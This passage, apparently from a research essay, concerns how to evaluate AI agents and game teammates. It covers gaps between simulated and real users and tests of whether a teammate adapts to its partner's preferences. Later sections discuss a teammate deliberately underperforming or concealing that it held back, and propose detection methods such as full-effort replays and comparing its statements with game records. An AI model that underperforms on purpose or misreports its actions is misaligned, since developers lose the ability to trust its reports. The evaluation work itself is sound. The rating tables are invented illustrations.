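The simulated users in HumanAgencyBench send only one message each. In longer conversations, simulated users also have to react to what the assistant does, and they react differently from people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer with the same AI agent in the same 165 airline and shop tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

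The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by providing more information at the start and complaining less when things went wrong. Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% were short, compared with 1.0% of those from GPT-4o, one of the models simulating customers. Simulated players who behaved this way would hide the failures that matter most for preferences about how to play. A simulated player might announce right away that they want to solve the puzzle alone, whereas a real one might mention it only after the teammate has solved it.

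Models also give overly generous ratings. When GPT-5.1 and the human customers rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1's ratings of willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 points higher, on a scale of only a few points. So asking a model whether it would play again is a poor substitute for letting a person choose whether to.

Changing only the model that plays the user can also shift an agent's success rate, by up to 9 percentage points in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). Simulated users also matched some groups of people less well than others, and were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

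Giving simulated users more detailed instructions doesn't easily solve this. Zhou and colleagues score simulated users from 0 to 100 on how closely they resemble people. One model's score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 when they told it how real customers behave. They recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

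In games, researchers can give simulated partners some of people's physical limits. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) gave partners delayed reactions and imperfect perception in a game about landing a spacecraft. The difference between these partners' play and that of 20 people was about 3.5 times the difference between one half of the human group and the other. For partners without the limits, it was 6.2 times.

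Simmons and colleagues plan a study with 100 people to test whether agents that do well with unfamiliar simulated partners also do well with human ones. But all their simulated partners aim only for a good landing, so tests with them can't show whether a teammate would respect a partner's wish to do the landing themselves. To test that, researchers would have to give simulated partners their own preferences, as Yu and colleagues did with secret rewards.

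### A test with partners who want opposite things

A teammate can do well on most of these measures by treating everyone the same way. One possible way to catch this, though not an established test, would be to have the same teammate play with two groups of people, one that wants to do the interesting part and one that just wants the result. The groups would need similar skill and identical tasks, so that only their preferences differed.

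Researchers should ask people what they want before play and hide the answers from the teammate, so that it has to find out by watching or asking. Assigning people preferences would be easier, but someone who is only pretending to want to solve a puzzle won't much mind losing the chance to. The table shows invented ratings out of 10.

| Teammate | Partners who want to do it themselves | Partners who want the result | Average with equal groups |
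|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Adapts to its partner | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

If a rating below 5 counts as a failure, the teammate that always yields fails half its partners, yet its average is only half a point lower than the adaptive teammate's. If three-quarters of the participants want to do things themselves, which is plausible among volunteers for a game study, its average rises to 7.5, higher than the adaptive teammate's, which rises only to 6.75. Researchers should therefore report each group's rating separately and judge the teammate mainly by the lower one.

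Evaluators should also compare how the teammate acts with partners who have different preferences. If it leaves the final move to 80% of the partners who want to make it and 30% of those who don't care, the difference is 50 percentage points. The difference would be zero for a teammate that always yields or never yields. With 50 people in each group and one decision per person, the margin of error would be about 17 points, so the test could detect a teammate that adapts strongly but might miss one that adapts a little.

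The teammate has no information at the start about which kind of partner it has, so researchers should analyze its first few decisions separately. They could also have each participant privately mark which puzzles they want to solve, then compare how the teammate handles marked and unmarked puzzles with the same person. This rules out other differences between the two groups as an explanation for the results. It is also a harder test, because the teammate can't pass by sorting people into two types.

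### Could the teammate have done more?

A teammate that leaves the final kill to its partner may be holding back, or it may not be good enough to make the kill even when its partner needs help. The partner's opinion won't settle which, because people sometimes prefer a weaker agent. In the coin-collecting experiments, they preferred a selfish agent with half its moves replaced at random to the same agent at full ability, presumably because the weaker one took fewer of their coins.

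A better check is to compare how the teammate normally plays with how it plays at full effort. Researchers can save the game at moments when the teammate and its partner could both go for the same thing, such as a monster, then replay those moments after telling the teammate to do whatever most helps the team's score. Suppose the teammate normally takes 2 out of 10 such monsters. If it takes 9 under the new instruction, it was holding back on about 7, but if it takes only 3, it was mostly unable to get them.

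Some teammates can't follow instructions, but developers can often change a setting or remove a rule. The agent that Gao and colleagues trained plays only to win when its threshold is set to 1. In the target-catching game, the Ignorant bot is in effect the Omit bot at full effort.

The full-effort check assumes that the teammate tries its best when asked. A teammate that underperforms on purpose in both conditions will look incapable. Researchers can look for signs of ability in other settings, such as play without a partner. They can also briefly train a copy of the teammate on the team's score. If the copy becomes strong after very little training, the original probably had most of the skill already.

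### Does it admit to holding back?

A teammate can also hold back and hide it. Developers need to know about hidden help, whatever they decide to tell players. If the teammate can talk, developers can ask what it was doing and compare its answer with the game's records and the full-effort test.

| At full effort, the teammate | Its explanation | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the kill | "I left that one for you." | It held back openly |
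| Makes the kill | "I tried, but I missed." | It may be concealing that it held back |
| Still can't make the kill | "I tried, but I missed." | It wasn't able to |
| Still can't make the kill | "I left that one for you." | It overestimates itself or is making an excuse |

One answer isn't enough to show that a teammate is concealing something. Even a good player sometimes misses, so researchers need to examine many similar moments and check where the teammate was aiming. A false answer may also be a mistake rather than a lie. In a teammate like PUBG Ally, which handles quick actions separately from its conversation with the player, the part that talks may not have access to the reason the other part didn't shoot.

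Asking the teammate in advance what it will do makes it harder for it to invent an explanation that fits what happened. Before each of 20 fights, researchers could ask whether it intends to leave the last enemy to the player, then count how often it does what it said. They should ask both as the player and as the developer. If the teammate tells the developer the truth but misleads the player, it can evidently describe its plans accurately, and the developer has to find out why it doesn't do so for players.
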